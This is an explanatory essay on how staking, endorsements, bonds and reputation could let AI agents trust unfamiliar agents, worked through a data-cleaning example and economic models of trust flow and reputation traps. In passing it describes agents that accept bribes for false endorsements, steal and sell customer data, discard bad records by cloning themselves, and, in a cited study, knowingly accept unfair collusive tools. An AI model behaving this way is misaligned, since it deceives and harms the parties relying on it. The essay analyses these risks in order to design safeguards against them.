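# Endorsement and staking as a basis for trust between AI agents

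## What it means to stake something on another agent's conduct

When one party stakes something on another's conduct, it vouches for the other and accepts a loss if the other behaves badly. People do this when they guarantee a loan or give a job reference. Recent papers in computer science and law propose the same arrangement for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to plan and carry out tasks with little human supervision. These agents have begun to buy services from other agents, and delegate work to them, without having dealt with them before.

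Suppose a retailer runs a purchasing agent and needs a customer file cleaned, with duplicate records merged and bad addresses corrected. The purchasing agent finds an unknown agent that offers to do the job cheaply. A third agent, which has dealt with the purchasing agent before, offers to vouch for the cleaner. The third agent is the sponsor, the cleaner is the endorsee, and the purchasing agent, which has to decide whether to hand over the file, is the relying party. The retailer is the purchasing agent's principal, the organisation it acts for. An endorsement is the sponsor's statement that the cleaner is competent or honest, whether or not the sponsor risks anything by making it. The stake is whatever the sponsor loses if the statement proves false.

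*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that the Model Context Protocol, which links agents to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol, through which agents find and message each other, define how parties communicate but not whether they deserve trust. Under Agent2Agent, an agent publishes an Agent Card describing its own skills and origin. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, call these cards self-claims and ask, "Who vouches for the Agent Card's accuracy?" Watching how an agent behaves is a weak substitute for having someone vouch for it. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that evidence from behaviour builds up only over repeated dealings and that a hostile counterparty can easily manipulate it.

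The purchasing agent faces two problems. The first is adverse selection. It does not know whether the cleaner is any good, and bad cleaners have reason to present themselves as good ones. The second is moral hazard. Even a competent cleaner may cut corners once it has the job, by skipping the hard records or keeping a copy of the customer list to sell. To address adverse selection, a sponsor needs information about the cleaner and a reason to report it truthfully. To address moral hazard, it also needs leverage over the cleaner, such as future work it can withhold, because information alone lets it predict what the cleaner will do but not change it.

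### Coleman's three intermediaries

The sociologist James Coleman studied go-betweens of this kind in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, published in the early 1980s. One of his examples, taken from Joseph Wechsberg's book *The Merchant Bankers*, concerns the London bank Hambros. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned the manager of the bank's Norwegian department. A shipyard in Amsterdam had repaired one of his ships and would not release it without a cash payment of £200,000. A weekend in the yard would cost him at least £20,000 in charter and crew expenses. The manager sent a telex asking a bank in Amsterdam to pay the yard, and within three minutes that bank confirmed that the money was available. Nobody signed a contract. On Coleman's reading, the Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner directly, but it trusted Hambros, which now owed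 it £200,000 whether or not the shipowner repaid.

Coleman calls this role the guarantor and distinguishes it from two others, the adviser and the entrepreneur. An adviser only recommends. In Coleman's example, a farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way, and a neighbour persuaded a second farmer, a stranger to the first, to bale the field. The second farmer relied on the neighbour's judgement. An entrepreneur gathers resources from several people who trust him and places those resources with others who are expected to produce a return, as some New York investment bankers did with money and Lyndon Johnson did with votes in the Senate.

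An adviser who makes a bad recommendation loses credibility with the people it advised, while a guarantor loses resources directly. In the data-cleaning case, an adviser would tell the purchasing agent that the cleaner is reliable, and a guarantor would promise to pay for the damage if the cleaner is unreliable. An entrepreneur would collect cleaning budgets from several buyers and divide the work among cleaners it chose. The buyers would have to trust the entrepreneur and might never learn who handled their files.

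Coleman argues that anyone who makes a business of this must know a great deal about the people seeking trust and look highly trustworthy to the people granting it. Looking trustworthy does not make up for a lack of knowledge. A rich sponsor that knows nothing about the cleaner can refund the retailer after a botched job, but its endorsement doesn't help predict whether the job will go well.

### How large the loss must be

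Coleman treats the decision to trust as a bet. Let *p* be the probability that the endorsee proves trustworthy, *G* the relying party's gain if it does, and *H* the relying party's loss if it does not. A risk-neutral relying party should trust the endorsee when *p*/(1 − *p*) exceeds *H*/*G*. Suppose a clean file is worth 20 dollars to the retailer and a ruined or stolen one costs it 80 dollars. The ratio *H*/*G* is 4, so the purchasing agent needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that the cleaner is trustworthy. If it starts out 60 per cent sure, it should refuse.

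A sponsor can change that answer in two ways. It can provide credible information, which might raise the purchasing agent's confidence from 60 to 90 per cent, enough to accept the cleaner. It can also offer a guarantee, which reduces the purchasing agent's loss if the cleaner fails. If the sponsor were certain to refund 60 of the 80 dollars after a failure, the loss would fall to 20 dollars and the purchasing agent would need only 50 per cent confidence. It could then accept the cleaner at 60 per cent without having learned anything new about it.

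Whether the information is credible depends on the sponsor's own bet. Let *b* be what the sponsor gains from a false endorsement; a bad cleaner might, for instance, pay a bribe for a good word. Let *d* be the probability that somebody detects the falsehood and makes the sponsor answer for it, and let *L* be what the sponsor then loses. A false endorsement brings in *b* for certain and costs *dL* on average, so it does not pay when

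*dL* ≥ *b*.

With a bribe of 10 dollars and a detection probability of 0.4, the sponsor must stand to lose at least 10/0.4, or 25 dollars. If the detection probability falls to 0.1, the required stake rises to 100 dollars. If a detected sponsor must also return the bribe, then at a probability of 0.4 it keeps the 10 dollars only 60 per cent of the time, and a further loss of 15 dollars is enough.

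This condition does not depend on the harm to the retailer. A 25-dollar stake deters a lie that earns the liar 10 dollars, even if the lie costs the retailer 80, but it would leave most of that loss uncompensated. A stake large enough for either deterrence or compensation may be too small for the other. The amounts needed for the two tend to rise together, because a thief can pay a larger bribe for a more valuable customer list.

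Honest sponsors also lose money, because a good cleaner sometimes fails by accident and whoever judges the failure sometimes errs. If an honest sponsor loses its stake in 5 per cent of cases, a stake of 25 dollars costs it 1.25 dollars per endorsement on average, and it will want a fee to cover that. A dishonest sponsor collects the same fee, which adds to its temptation. When the fee exactly covers the honest sponsor's expected loss, the stake must be at least the bribe divided by the difference between the dishonest and honest sponsors' chances of losing it, which is 10/(0.4 − 0.05), or about 28.6 dollars. If bad endorsements are no more likely than good ones to lose the sponsor its stake, no stake is large enough. Tying up money in stakes is a further cost. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) leaves for future work the question of whether very high collateral requirements defeat their own purpose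 by wiping out the profit from honest operation.

### Reputation, relationships and money

The loss *L* can take several forms. A reputational stake is the sponsor's standing with everyone who might learn of the bad endorsement. Its size depends on how widely the endorsement becomes known and how much of the sponsor's future business depends on its reputation, so a sponsor about to leave the market has little reputational stake. A relational stake is one relationship that the sponsor values and could lose. The injured party can end that relationship on its own, without publicity or proof to an outsider.

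In *Trust and Social Collateral*, the economists Karlan, Mobius and colleagues (2009) argue that the shipowner in the Hambros story borrowed against two business relationships, his own with Hambros in London and Hambros's with the Amsterdam bank. Had he defaulted, the Amsterdam bank could have asked Hambros to pay or put their dealings at risk, and Hambros could presumably have recovered the money from him. They find the same structure in Chinese business practice, where an intermediary called a *zhongjian ren* introduces a buyer to a supplier and assures the supplier of compensation for early outlays such as samples. If the buyer exploits the supplier and nobody makes amends, the intermediary's relationships suffer. Both cases are anecdotes, which they use to motivate a formal model of how much trust a whole network can support.

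A financial stake is usually a bond, money that the sponsor sets aside in advance and forfeits if a defined failure occurs. Confiscating all or part of it is usually called slashing. One advantage of a bond is that the relying party knows its size before deciding whether to rely on the agent. However, an adjudicator must decide whether a failure has occurred, and it is harder to establish that a file is badly cleaned than that a loan is unpaid. Allen and colleagues object to relying on reputation alone because a bad reputation forms only after the harm. Slashing also comes after the harm, but by then a third party already holds the money and can pass it to the victim.

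The cleaner could also post a bond itself instead of using a sponsor. The loss then falls on the party whose conduct is in question, which works well against moral hazard. It can also ease adverse selection, since a cleaner that expects to fail often will find the bond expensive. But a newcomer may have no money to post, and its bond doesn't add anyone else's opinion of it. A sponsor brings capital and a second source of knowledge, but it also creates a gap between the party that acts and the party that pays. Hambros could close that gap because it could put pressure on the shipowner, while an agent that met the cleaner last week may have no way to do the same.

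### Who could stand behind an AI agent

In the data-cleaning case the sponsor is another agent, which may know the cleaner's work from earlier jobs. The cleaner's developer could vouch for it instead. A developer has test results and hears about faults from many customers, but a single defect in the underlying model could trigger the developer's guarantees for every copy at once. The firm that deploys the cleaner chooses its tools and permissions, and the law may hold that firm responsible even without an endorsement. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), in which a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

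An insurer could also bear the risk. *The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a scheme in which every agent carries liability insurance, and the insurer pays the victim and then recovers what it can from the agent's stake, its sponsor or its auditors. The paper recommends starting with full liability for the human creator or operator and moving gradually towards insurance and agents' own stakes, because fully liable sponsors will control their agents tightly and so limit what the agents can do. A party relying on an agent might well consider that control a benefit.

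Hambros had a name it could not easily shed, its own money, and a legal existence that let others sue it. An AI agent acting as guarantor has none of these by default. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, say that agents lack "identity friction", because an agent under sanction can potentially clone itself and obtain new credentials, whereas people find it hard to change their bodies and social ties. Abandoning a bad record in this way, known as whitewashing, wipes out a reputational stake. There are signs that agent identities are already easy to create. Reid and colleagues report that on Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers could establish only about 17,000 human principals behind more than 1.5 million agents. A count of endorsements is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent sponsors, although the figures do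 not prove fraud, since one person may run many agents openly.

An agent may control a payment wallet, but the money in it normally belongs to the agent's principal. Forfeiting a bond therefore hurts the principal, who can respond by supervising or reconfiguring the agent. It is less clear whether the prospect of that loss restrains the agent when it chooses what to do. Allen and colleagues hold that AI agents respond less than people do to financial, legal and reputational concerns. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, expect a competent agent to avoid any sanction that on balance impedes its goal, whether or not it has feelings. These positions are compatible if the loss directly affects what the agent is pursuing, for example when the forfeited money would have paid for computing power it needs. Both positions rest on argument here, and experiments are needed to measure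 how strongly a given model reacts to a stake.

Legal standing is the third gap. Leibo and colleagues observe that nobody can sue an AI agent that lacks legal personhood, and that its owner may escape liability by arguing that they neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's decision. Arbel and colleagues would start by identifying agents in two ways. "Thin" identity ties each act to a human principal, and "thick" identity picks out the agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals. Thin identity can be enough when a developer or deploying firm posts the stake, but a stake posted by the agent also needs thick identity, because a penalty that falls on a different agent deters nobody. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, owned by people and run by AI systems, that could hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Their prediction that such entities would settle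 into stable, law-abiding units is theoretical.

Leibo and colleagues also doubt that requiring a human or corporate sponsor for every agent would be enough, because an owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous companies. They point to maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner fails to appear. For agents whose owners are known, they borrow the *peculium* from Roman law. This was a fund that an owner granted to a slave for doing business, and it capped the owner's liability. A digital version would require an agent to have registered capital or insurance before it trades. If the cleaner's owner cannot be found, such a fund may be the retailer's only source of payment.

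## Theory: when a recommender has enough to lose

A sponsor gains nothing from a false endorsement when its expected loss is at least as large as the bribe. Two economic models cover what determines each amount. Karlan and colleagues derive the sponsor's loss from the relationships that connect it to the relying party, and the largest bribe from what a bad candidate would gain by getting the job. *Reputation, Competition, and Lies in Labor Market Recommendations* (Câmara, Jia and Raffiee, 2022) models a sponsor whose loss depends on its reputation, when the employer cannot see how tempted the sponsor is to lie.

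### Relationships as collateral

Suppose that Sara wants to borrow Tom's car in a place where no court will enforce the loan. Every relationship in their community has a value to the two people in it, either because they enjoy it or because they expect to profit from later dealings. Karlan and colleagues call this value the capacity of the link. Their game has five stages:

1. Sara needs the car. Everyone knows its value, *V*.
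2. Sara proposes a set of payments that she and others will make if she fails to return the car. If anyone involved refuses, Tom keeps the car.
3. After using the car, Sara either returns it or sells it and pockets *V*.
4. Everyone sees what she did. If she sold the car, each person who promised a payment either makes it in full or pays nothing, and anyone who pays nothing loses the relationship with the person they let down.
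5. Everyone enjoys the relationships that remain.

At the fourth stage, nobody will pay more to keep a relationship than it is worth to them, so a promise from one person to another is believable only up to the capacity of the link between them.

In the simplest of the paper's three small networks, Sara and Tom know only each other, and their relationship is worth 2. Sara would pay up to 2 to keep it, so Tom can lend her an asset worth up to 2.

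A common friend, Una, can raise the borrowing limit. Her relationship with Sara is worth 3, and her relationship with Tom is worth 4. If Sara defaults, she will pay Una 3 to keep Una's friendship, and Una will pass the 3 on to Tom to keep his friendship. The route through Una adds min(3, 4) = 3, so the limit rises to 2 + 3 = 5. One unit of Una's relationship with Tom goes unused, because she would lose money if she promised him more than she could collect from Sara.

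In the third network, Sara and Tom have no direct relationship but share two friends, Una and Victor. Una's links are worth 3 and 4, as before. Victor's link is worth 2 with Sara but only 1 with Tom, so Victor can vouch for 1. Sara can therefore borrow up to min(3, 4) + min(2, 1) = 4 from Tom, twice as much as she could from her acquaintance in the simplest network.

### Side deals and the maximum flow

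It matters in this model that the payments end up with Tom. Suppose Sara has a cousin who knows nobody else in the network, and their relationship is worth more than the car. Sara could promise to pay her cousin more than the car's value if she fails to return it. She would then return the car if everyone kept to the plan, but she and her cousin could instead agree privately to sell it and split the money, leaving Tom with nothing. Una could make the same deal with Sara if Una only had to punish Sara and owed Tom nothing. Karlan and colleagues therefore accept only arrangements that the borrower cannot profitably undo through a private agreement with some of the others.

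Under that requirement, they prove that Tom can safely lend if and only if *V* is no larger than the maximum flow from Sara to Tom, which is the trust flow between them. If the links are pipes whose widths are their capacities, the maximum flow is the most that can run from Sara to Tom without overfilling any pipe and without anything collecting on the way.

Such a loan is safe because a flow of size *V* can serve as the list of promised payments. Every promise stays within the capacity of its link, so everyone will pay. Each go-between pays out exactly what it receives. A default costs Sara *V* in total, so she gains nothing by selling the car.

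We can see why Tom cannot safely lend more by dividing the network into two groups, with Sara in one and Tom in the other, and adding up the values of the links between them. Ford and Fulkerson (1956) proved that the smallest such total, the minimum cut, equals the maximum flow. In the third network, the minimum cut separates Sara and Victor from Una and Tom. The links between the two groups are Sara's with Una, worth 3, and Victor's with Tom, worth 1. If Tom lent an asset worth 4.5, Sara and Victor could sell it, abandon relationships worth 4, and share a profit of 0.5.

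For the same reason, adding sponsors may not raise the limit. Victor could bring in a hundred friends to vouch for Sara, but if none of them had a relationship with Una or Tom, the limit would stay at 4. *AgentValve* (2026) applies the same property to payments between software agents, where one operator can create all hundred sponsors.

The limit covers one loan at a time. If Una vouched for twenty borrowers at once, each for 3, based on the same friendship with Tom, they could all default and take 60 from him, while Una would lose a friendship worth only 4. The paper extends the model to people who can pay only a limited total. If Sara could pay at most 3.5, the limit in the third network would fall from 4 to 3.5. But this extension also covers only the payments behind a single loan, so a market in which sponsors vouch for many agents needs another rule for dividing a relationship's value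 among them.

The shape of the network matters as well as its size. Suppose Sara has four separate paths of capacity 1 to other people. If they lead to four different people, she can borrow up to 1 from each. If two paths lead to each of two people, she can borrow up to 2 from either. Karlan and colleagues show that the second, tighter network is better where large transactions contribute more to welfare, and the first, looser one is better where small favours do. A purchasing agent in a tight network could entrust a more valuable customer file to its contacts, but it would have fewer cleaners to choose from.

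### When an honest borrower looks like a thief

In the basic game everyone can tell whether Sara defaulted on purpose. An appendix to the paper drops this. With probability *p*, a third party steals the asset after the borrower has used it, and the lender cannot tell such a loss from a false report by the borrower. A thief who sells the asset recovers only a fraction φ of its value. Each party to a relationship may also stop valuing it, with a small probability ε. The borrowing limit then becomes

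trust flow × (1 − ε)² / [φ + *p*(1 − φ)].

With a trust flow of 4, ε = 0.05 and φ = 0.5, the limit is 4 × 0.9025/0.55, or about 6.6, if accidents happen 10 per cent of the time. It is higher than 4 because theft now brings in only half the asset's value. If accidents happen half the time, the limit falls to about 4.8. An honest borrower who suffers an accident has to pay as much as a thief, because nobody can tell an accident from a theft. Frequent accidents therefore lower the amount the arrangement can secure and make it expensive for honest participants.

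### What a bad candidate can pay for a recommendation

The same reasoning applies to endorsements. Karlan and colleagues consider an employer who cannot tell whether a job candidate is good, although the candidate's friends can. The friends can recommend the candidate, but a bad candidate can bribe them to do it. Before anyone makes a recommendation, the friends and others in the network agree on payments to the employer if the candidate turns out to be bad.

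In the data-cleaning case, suppose a good cleaner's work is worth 100 dollars to the retailer, a bad one's is worth 20, and half the cleaners on the open market are good. The work of a cleaner picked at random is then worth 60 dollars on average, and the going fee is 30. The work of a cleaner known to be good is worth 40 dollars more than that average. If the cleaner can bargain for a quarter of the extra value, its fee rises by 10 dollars to 40.

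A bad cleaner that passes for good therefore earns 10 dollars more than it would on the open market. It will not pay more than 10 dollars in bribes, because beyond that it would do better to take ordinary work. In general, let *y* be the value of a good worker, *m* the average value on the open market, and α the share of the difference that a good worker captures in bargaining. Recommendations can be credible if and only if

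trust flow between the recommenders and the employer ≥ α(*y* − *m*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 0.25 × (100 − 60) = 10. A sponsor whose relationship with the purchasing agent is worth 8 dollars isn't credible, because a bad cleaner could pay it 9 dollars and still profit. A second sponsor with a separate relationship worth 5 dollars would bring the trust flow to 13 dollars, which is enough if the purchasing agent requires both endorsements. If it required only one, the cleaner would only have to bribe the sponsor with less to lose.

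The paper's introduction describes the threshold more loosely, as the sensitivity of the employer's profits to the worker's type, but the formal condition is weaker than that suggests. The retailer gains 30 dollars from finding a good cleaner, and the total gain is 40 dollars, yet 10 dollars of trust flow is enough. If good cleaners could bargain for half the extra value, the required trust flow would double to 20 dollars, even though the quality of the work would be the same.

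The condition does not include the cleaner's ties to its sponsors. In the model, these ties have unlimited capacity because a bribe paid on the spot requires no trust between the parties. Only the sponsors' ties to the employer protect the employer. A close relationship with the cleaner may well help a sponsor learn whether the cleaner is good, but in the model it does not make the sponsor's word more believable.

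Two assumptions keep the required stake low. The first is that everyone learns the worker's quality for certain after the hire. If the purchasing agent missed some of the bad cleaners, the stake would have to be larger than the bribe. The second is that a rejected candidate still gets ordinary work at the going rate. An unknown software agent may get no work without an endorsement. Being endorsed would then gain it the entire 40-dollar fee, less the cost of running the job, and it could offer most of that as a bribe. A cleaner that plans to sell the customer list could offer more.

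For human labour markets, the model predicts that people who find work through recommendations earn more, especially in jobs that require more skill. Karlan and colleagues cite the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who found in the 1970s that people in his sample got fewer than half of the jobs paying under 10,000 dollars a year through contacts, but more than three-quarters of those paying over 25,000. The pattern fits the theory, but it could also arise because better-paid people have more useful contacts.

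### Borrowing in two Peruvian shantytowns

Karlan and colleagues tested the borrowing model with a 2005 survey of 299 households in two poor communities on the northern edge of Lima. Interviewers asked each household head and spouse to name up to ten people in the community they spent the most time with, and to say which of these people had lent them money in the past twelve months. The survey recorded 254 informal loans averaging 76 soles, about 23 dollars. At least one member had borrowed this way in 46 per cent of households.

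The study used time spent together as a stand-in for the value of a friendship, which can't be observed. It sorted links into weak, medium and strong thirds and counted the paths between each borrower and possible lender, including only direct links and paths through one common friend. A path through a friend took the strength of its weaker link. Because the size of a loan depends on how much the borrower wants as well as how much the lender will risk, the study examined which friends each person borrowed from rather than comparing loan sizes with the predicted limit.

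People borrowed more from friends they were more strongly connected to. Each additional strong path multiplied the estimated chance of borrowing from a given friend by about 2.7, and each additional medium path by 1.44, while weak paths had no clear effect. About 42 per cent of all loans were between pairs above the borrower's average in both direct time and time through common friends, compared with 14.5 per cent between pairs below average in both.

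The theory also predicts that a path through a friend should count as much as a direct link of the same strength, and that only the path's weaker link should matter. The tests rejected neither prediction, but they were not very demanding. A strong path through a friend had an estimated effect about 60 per cent as large as that of a strong direct link, though the estimate is too uncertain to rule out an equal effect or a much smaller one. For paths that joined a medium and a strong link, the stronger link added 0.07 to the estimated effect, with a standard error of 0.27. If the effect depended on the average strength of the two links, as it might if friends mainly passed on information, the stronger link would have added roughly 0.3. The standard error is too large to distinguish 0.07 from 0.3, so the paper's claim of "strong evidence" for the weakest-link rule is overstated.

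The correlations also don't show why people lend to close friends. They may care about these friends or know that they can repay. Karlan and colleagues acknowledge that borrowing may cause people to spend more time together. The survey recorded who lent to whom, but not what happened to a common friend after a default. A field experiment with loan cosigners in Peru comes closer to addressing that question.

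### Reputation and private temptation

In the job model of Karlan and colleagues, the employer can work out the largest bribe a candidate might pay. Câmara and colleagues study a sponsor, which they call an adviser, whose temptation is private. The sponsor knows whether its candidate is good or bad, and it gains a benefit *b*, between 0 and 1, if the employer hires the candidate. The employer knows how such benefits vary across sponsors but not how large this sponsor's benefit is. The benefit may come from friendship. For people who recommend products on social media, Câmara and colleagues interpret it as what the seller is willing to pay.

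The sponsor recommends the candidate or stays silent. The employer then compares the candidate with the best alternative it has found, whose quality the sponsor does not know. If the employer hires a recommended candidate, the sponsor's reputation rises if the candidate proves good and falls if the candidate proves bad. Let *L*(*r*) be the loss that this fall causes a sponsor with reputation *r*. The paper's main assumption is that *L*(*r*) increases with *r*, so a sponsor with a high reputation has more to lose than one with a low reputation. The paper's justification is the familiar observation that reputations are slow to build and quick to lose.

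A sponsor with a good candidate always recommends. When the candidate is bad, silence gives this away, and the employer hires only if its alternative is even worse. Let *F*(low) be the chance of that, and *F*(rec) the chance that the employer hires a recommended candidate. By lying, the sponsor raises the chance of receiving *b* from *F*(low) to *F*(rec). It pays *L*(*r*) only if the employer hires the candidate, which happens with probability *F*(rec). It therefore lies when

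*b* × [*F*(rec) − *F*(low)] / *F*(rec) > *L*(*r*).

*F*(rec) depends in turn on how often sponsors lie, because an employer that expects lies trusts a recommendation less. The paper proves that exactly one threshold for *b* is consistent with the belief it produces.

Suppose half of all candidates are good, with quality 0.8, and half are bad, with quality 0.2. The quality of the employer's alternative is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the chance of a hire equals the candidate's expected quality. Sponsors' private benefits are also spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a sponsor loses 1/3 from a bad hire, sponsors with a benefit above 0.5 lie. The employer then receives recommendations for all the good candidates and half the bad ones, so it believes that a recommended candidate is good with probability 2/3 and has an expected quality of 0.6. At the threshold, the expected gain from lying divided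 by the chance of a hire is 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1/3, which equals the sponsor's loss from a bad hire.

Lying stops completely when the loss reaches [*F*(high) − *F*(low)]/*F*(high), where *F*(high) is the chance of a hire when the employer fully trusts the recommendation. In the example this is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.75. The loss can be smaller than the largest possible benefit because an honest sponsor still sometimes gets its benefit, when the employer has no one better than the bad candidate.

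### The reputation trap

Sponsors with little reputation lie more often, and detected lies reduce their reputation further. Câmara and colleagues call this a "reputation trap". It arises when a bad hire costs a well-regarded sponsor enough and a good hire adds little to the standing of a poorly regarded one. Continuing the example, suppose that a bad hire halves a sponsor's reputation and a good hire increases it by a quarter, and that reputation is worth its own number to the sponsor. The model then gives these results:

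| Reputation before | Loss from a bad hire | Bad candidates recommended | Chance that a recommended candidate is good | Expected reputation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 84% | 54% | 0.19 |
| 0.67 | 0.33 | 50% | 67% | 0.67 |
| 1.00 | 0.50 | 29% | 78% | 1.04 |
| 1.50 | 0.75 | 0% | 100% | 1.65 |

Sponsors with a reputation below about 0.67 can expect it to fall further, while those above that level can expect it to rise. No sponsor is honest or dishonest by nature, and they differ only in their reputations and private benefits. The trap for low-reputation sponsors depends on how quickly reputations recover. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, it would disappear if a good hire added as much reputation as a bad one removed.

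A registry may start every new sponsor with a reputation near zero to discourage people from discarding bad records. New sponsors then have little to lose, so they have the least reason to be truthful. Starting them higher gives them something to lose, but anyone who returns under a new name gets the same higher reputation. Câmara and colleagues do not model changes of identity.

The model also covers only one period, not a long sequence of recommendations, and it assumes that a reputation is worth something at the end of that period. The trap therefore describes only the expected direction of a single step, and a sponsor could still escape it after a run of good candidates.

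The paper also considers a sponsor that misjudges its candidates. The results still hold if the sponsor's information is fairly accurate. If the information is poor, a sponsor with a small private benefit may stay silent even about a candidate it believes to be good, since it gains little from the hire and an honest mistake would damage its reputation. The sponsors that still recommend are then disproportionately those with something to gain. This is worrying for an agent market because the least biased sponsors are the ones most worth keeping.

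### The employer's other options

A sponsor's gain from lying also depends on whom else the employer could hire. In the worked case, suppose better candidates become available at the top of the market, so someone of quality 0.6 now wins 52 per cent of the time instead of 60. A known bad candidate still wins 20 per cent of the time. The lie is now less useful, so before the employer revises its beliefs, the benefit needed to justify it rises from 0.5 to about 0.54. Sponsors lie less, and the employer gains from both the better alternatives and the better advice.

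Better candidates at the bottom of the market have the opposite effect, making sponsors lie more. If a known bad candidate now wins only 10 per cent of the time, a sponsor loses more by staying silent, and the benefit needed to justify a lie falls to 0.4. Câmara and colleagues show that the employer can end up worse off overall, even though its alternatives have improved.

The employer's market also determines whether sponsors have a natural reason to build a reputation. Suppose most of the alternatives are strong, so that a candidate of quality *x* wins with probability *x*². A sponsor that recommends everyone gets 25 per cent of its candidates hired, because the employer treats each of them as average, while a fully trusted sponsor gets 34 per cent hired. If most of the alternatives are weak, so that the probability of winning is 1 − (1 − *x*)², the indiscriminate sponsor places 75 per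 cent of its candidates and the trusted one 66 per cent. An average candidate is then usually good enough to win, and an honest sponsor only draws attention to the bad ones. The employer may therefore need to reward reliable sponsors in some other way, and the paper suggests pay rises and promotions for sponsors who are the employer's own staff.

In another extension, which suits new software agents well, the employer may not know whether a candidate has a sponsor. A candidate without a recommendation is then not obviously bad, so a sponsor's lie improves a bad candidate's chances less. If half the candidates in the worked case had no sponsor and the loss stayed at 1/3, the share of bad candidates' sponsors who lie would fall from 50 to about 19 per cent.

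### Preventing lies and allowing for them

In the job model of Karlan and colleagues, a recommendation is either fully credible or worthless. If the sponsors' relationships with the employer are worth more than the largest bribe, bad candidates never get jobs through the network. If they are worth less, the employer hires on the open market instead. In the model of Câmara and colleagues, most recommendations are partly credible, and the employer discounts them for the share it expects to be lies.

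The difference comes mainly from what the employer knows. If it knows the largest bribe a sponsor could be offered, it can require a stake that covers it. If only the sponsor knows how strong the temptation is, the same stake restrains only some sponsors. A relying party that needs 80 per cent confidence, as the purchasing agent did in the first example, could accept endorsements only from sponsors that recommend at most a quarter of their bad candidates, which requires a reputation of about 1.06 in the table. Sponsors below that level would be unsuitable for this job, although some might be good enough for one that needs less confidence.

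The two papers also differ on whether the victim is compensated. In the relationship model, the payments go to the lender or employer, and those backing a loan are large enough to cover the loss. In the reputation model, the sponsor loses standing, but the employer is still left with the bad hire. A reputation-based arrangement would therefore also need insurance or a bond if the relying party could not afford the loss.

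Neither paper fully explains where the stake comes from. One takes the value of each relationship as given, and the other the value of a reputation. Karlan and colleagues point to later work by Mobius and Szeidl, two of the paper's authors, in which part of a link's value comes from the future business it makes possible. In that version, trust can collapse in a chain, because when one party stops dealing with another, both have less to offer their remaining partners. Software agents have no friendships, so the links between them would get all their value from future business.

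### Do the assumptions hold for software agents?

Both models depend on someone noticing failure. A lender sees whether the car came back, and an employer eventually sees how a worker performs. For some computing tasks, the evidence could be better. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* lists several ways of checking work in high-value cases, including having other agents with money at stake rerun the task, cryptographic proofs, and attestation by secure hardware. If a second agent repeats the cleaning job, the retailer can find out whether duplicate records remain, but not whether the first agent kept a copy of the customer list. Unlike a borrower who sells the car, an agent can sell the list and still return it.

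Blame is even harder to establish when several agents handle the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for audits that can distinguish an agent's failure to carry out a task from a malicious instruction it received. Without that distinction, a sponsor may lose its stake because the retailer's own agent gave bad instructions. In the accident model, such losses raise costs for honest parties and reduce trust overall. The paper also describes reputation as a collection of signed credentials for particular kinds of work. Such credentials should predict performance better than one general score. But a sponsor has less to lose if a bad endorsement in data cleaning damages only its standing in data cleaning.

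The assumption that a sponsor values future dealings is more doubtful. *The Agent Economy* argues that trust between machines cannot rest on social mechanisms, since nobody can shame an agent into compliance. This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it does not rule out the relationship model, which can work on expected profit alone. If a sponsor expects to make 50 cents on each of the next 40 jobs from the purchasing agent, the relationship could be worth up to 20 dollars to whoever receives the money, but only if the sponsor could not easily replace the work. If it could earn 45 cents a job from another customer, losing this one would cost it 2 dollars. In open markets where agents can switch partners at once, any single relationship would therefore provide little collateral.

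The threat to end a relationship must also be believable. In Karlan and colleagues' model, it is believable because a broken promise shows that someone no longer values the friendship, so the other person prefers to stay away. A purchasing agent may keep using a sponsor after a bad endorsement because it has instructions to take the cheapest offer, because it keeps no record of past failures, or because the sponsor is convenient. An operator could write a rule that cuts off any sponsor after a bad endorsement, and software might follow it more consistently than people do. The sponsor would still need an identity that it could not easily replace. *Tempting the Agent* studies reputation without assuming such an identity, but leaves unreliable feedback and strategic reviewers to later research.

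Both models allow for secret payments. Karlan and colleagues require enough trust flow to make a bribe unprofitable, and in the other model the payment can be part of the sponsor's hidden benefit. The relying party needs a reasonable estimate of how large the payment could be. In a labour market, it can base this estimate on the wage. But an agent that handles customer lists or payment credentials may be able to sell them for far more than its fee, and the purchasing agent may have no idea what they would sell for.

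Some evidence suggests that language models would take part in such deals. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents accepted collusive tools that they acknowledged were unfair, at rates that varied with their objectives and the wording of the offer. Those agents were competing with one another rather than vouching for anyone, so the result does not measure how large a bribe a sponsor would accept.

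The sponsor and the cleaner may also have the same owner, in which case no bribe is needed. In the relationship model, both would then be on the borrower's side of the cut, and the purchasing agent could safely entrust them with no more than the value of the relationships that cross the cut. Those relationships may be worth almost nothing to an owner who created the sponsor last week and can create another tomorrow.

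## Theory: financial bonds when an identity can be discarded

Reputation does not restrain a sponsor that can escape a bad record by returning under a new name. Where new names are easy to get, other agents therefore have to decide how to treat newcomers as a group.

### What newcomers have to pay

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how this whitewashing harms everyone else. Players meet in random pairs each period and either cooperate or cheat. Two cooperators get 1 each. If one player cheats and the other cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Two cheats get 0 each. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a name has done, but anyone can take a new name for free.

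If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who cheated last time, and no one would gain by cheating. When players can change names freely, a cheat can return as a newcomer. In theory, the players could keep everyone honest by threatening to stop cooperating for good if anyone ever cheats, but then a single accident, such as one person hitting the wrong key, would end cooperation permanently.

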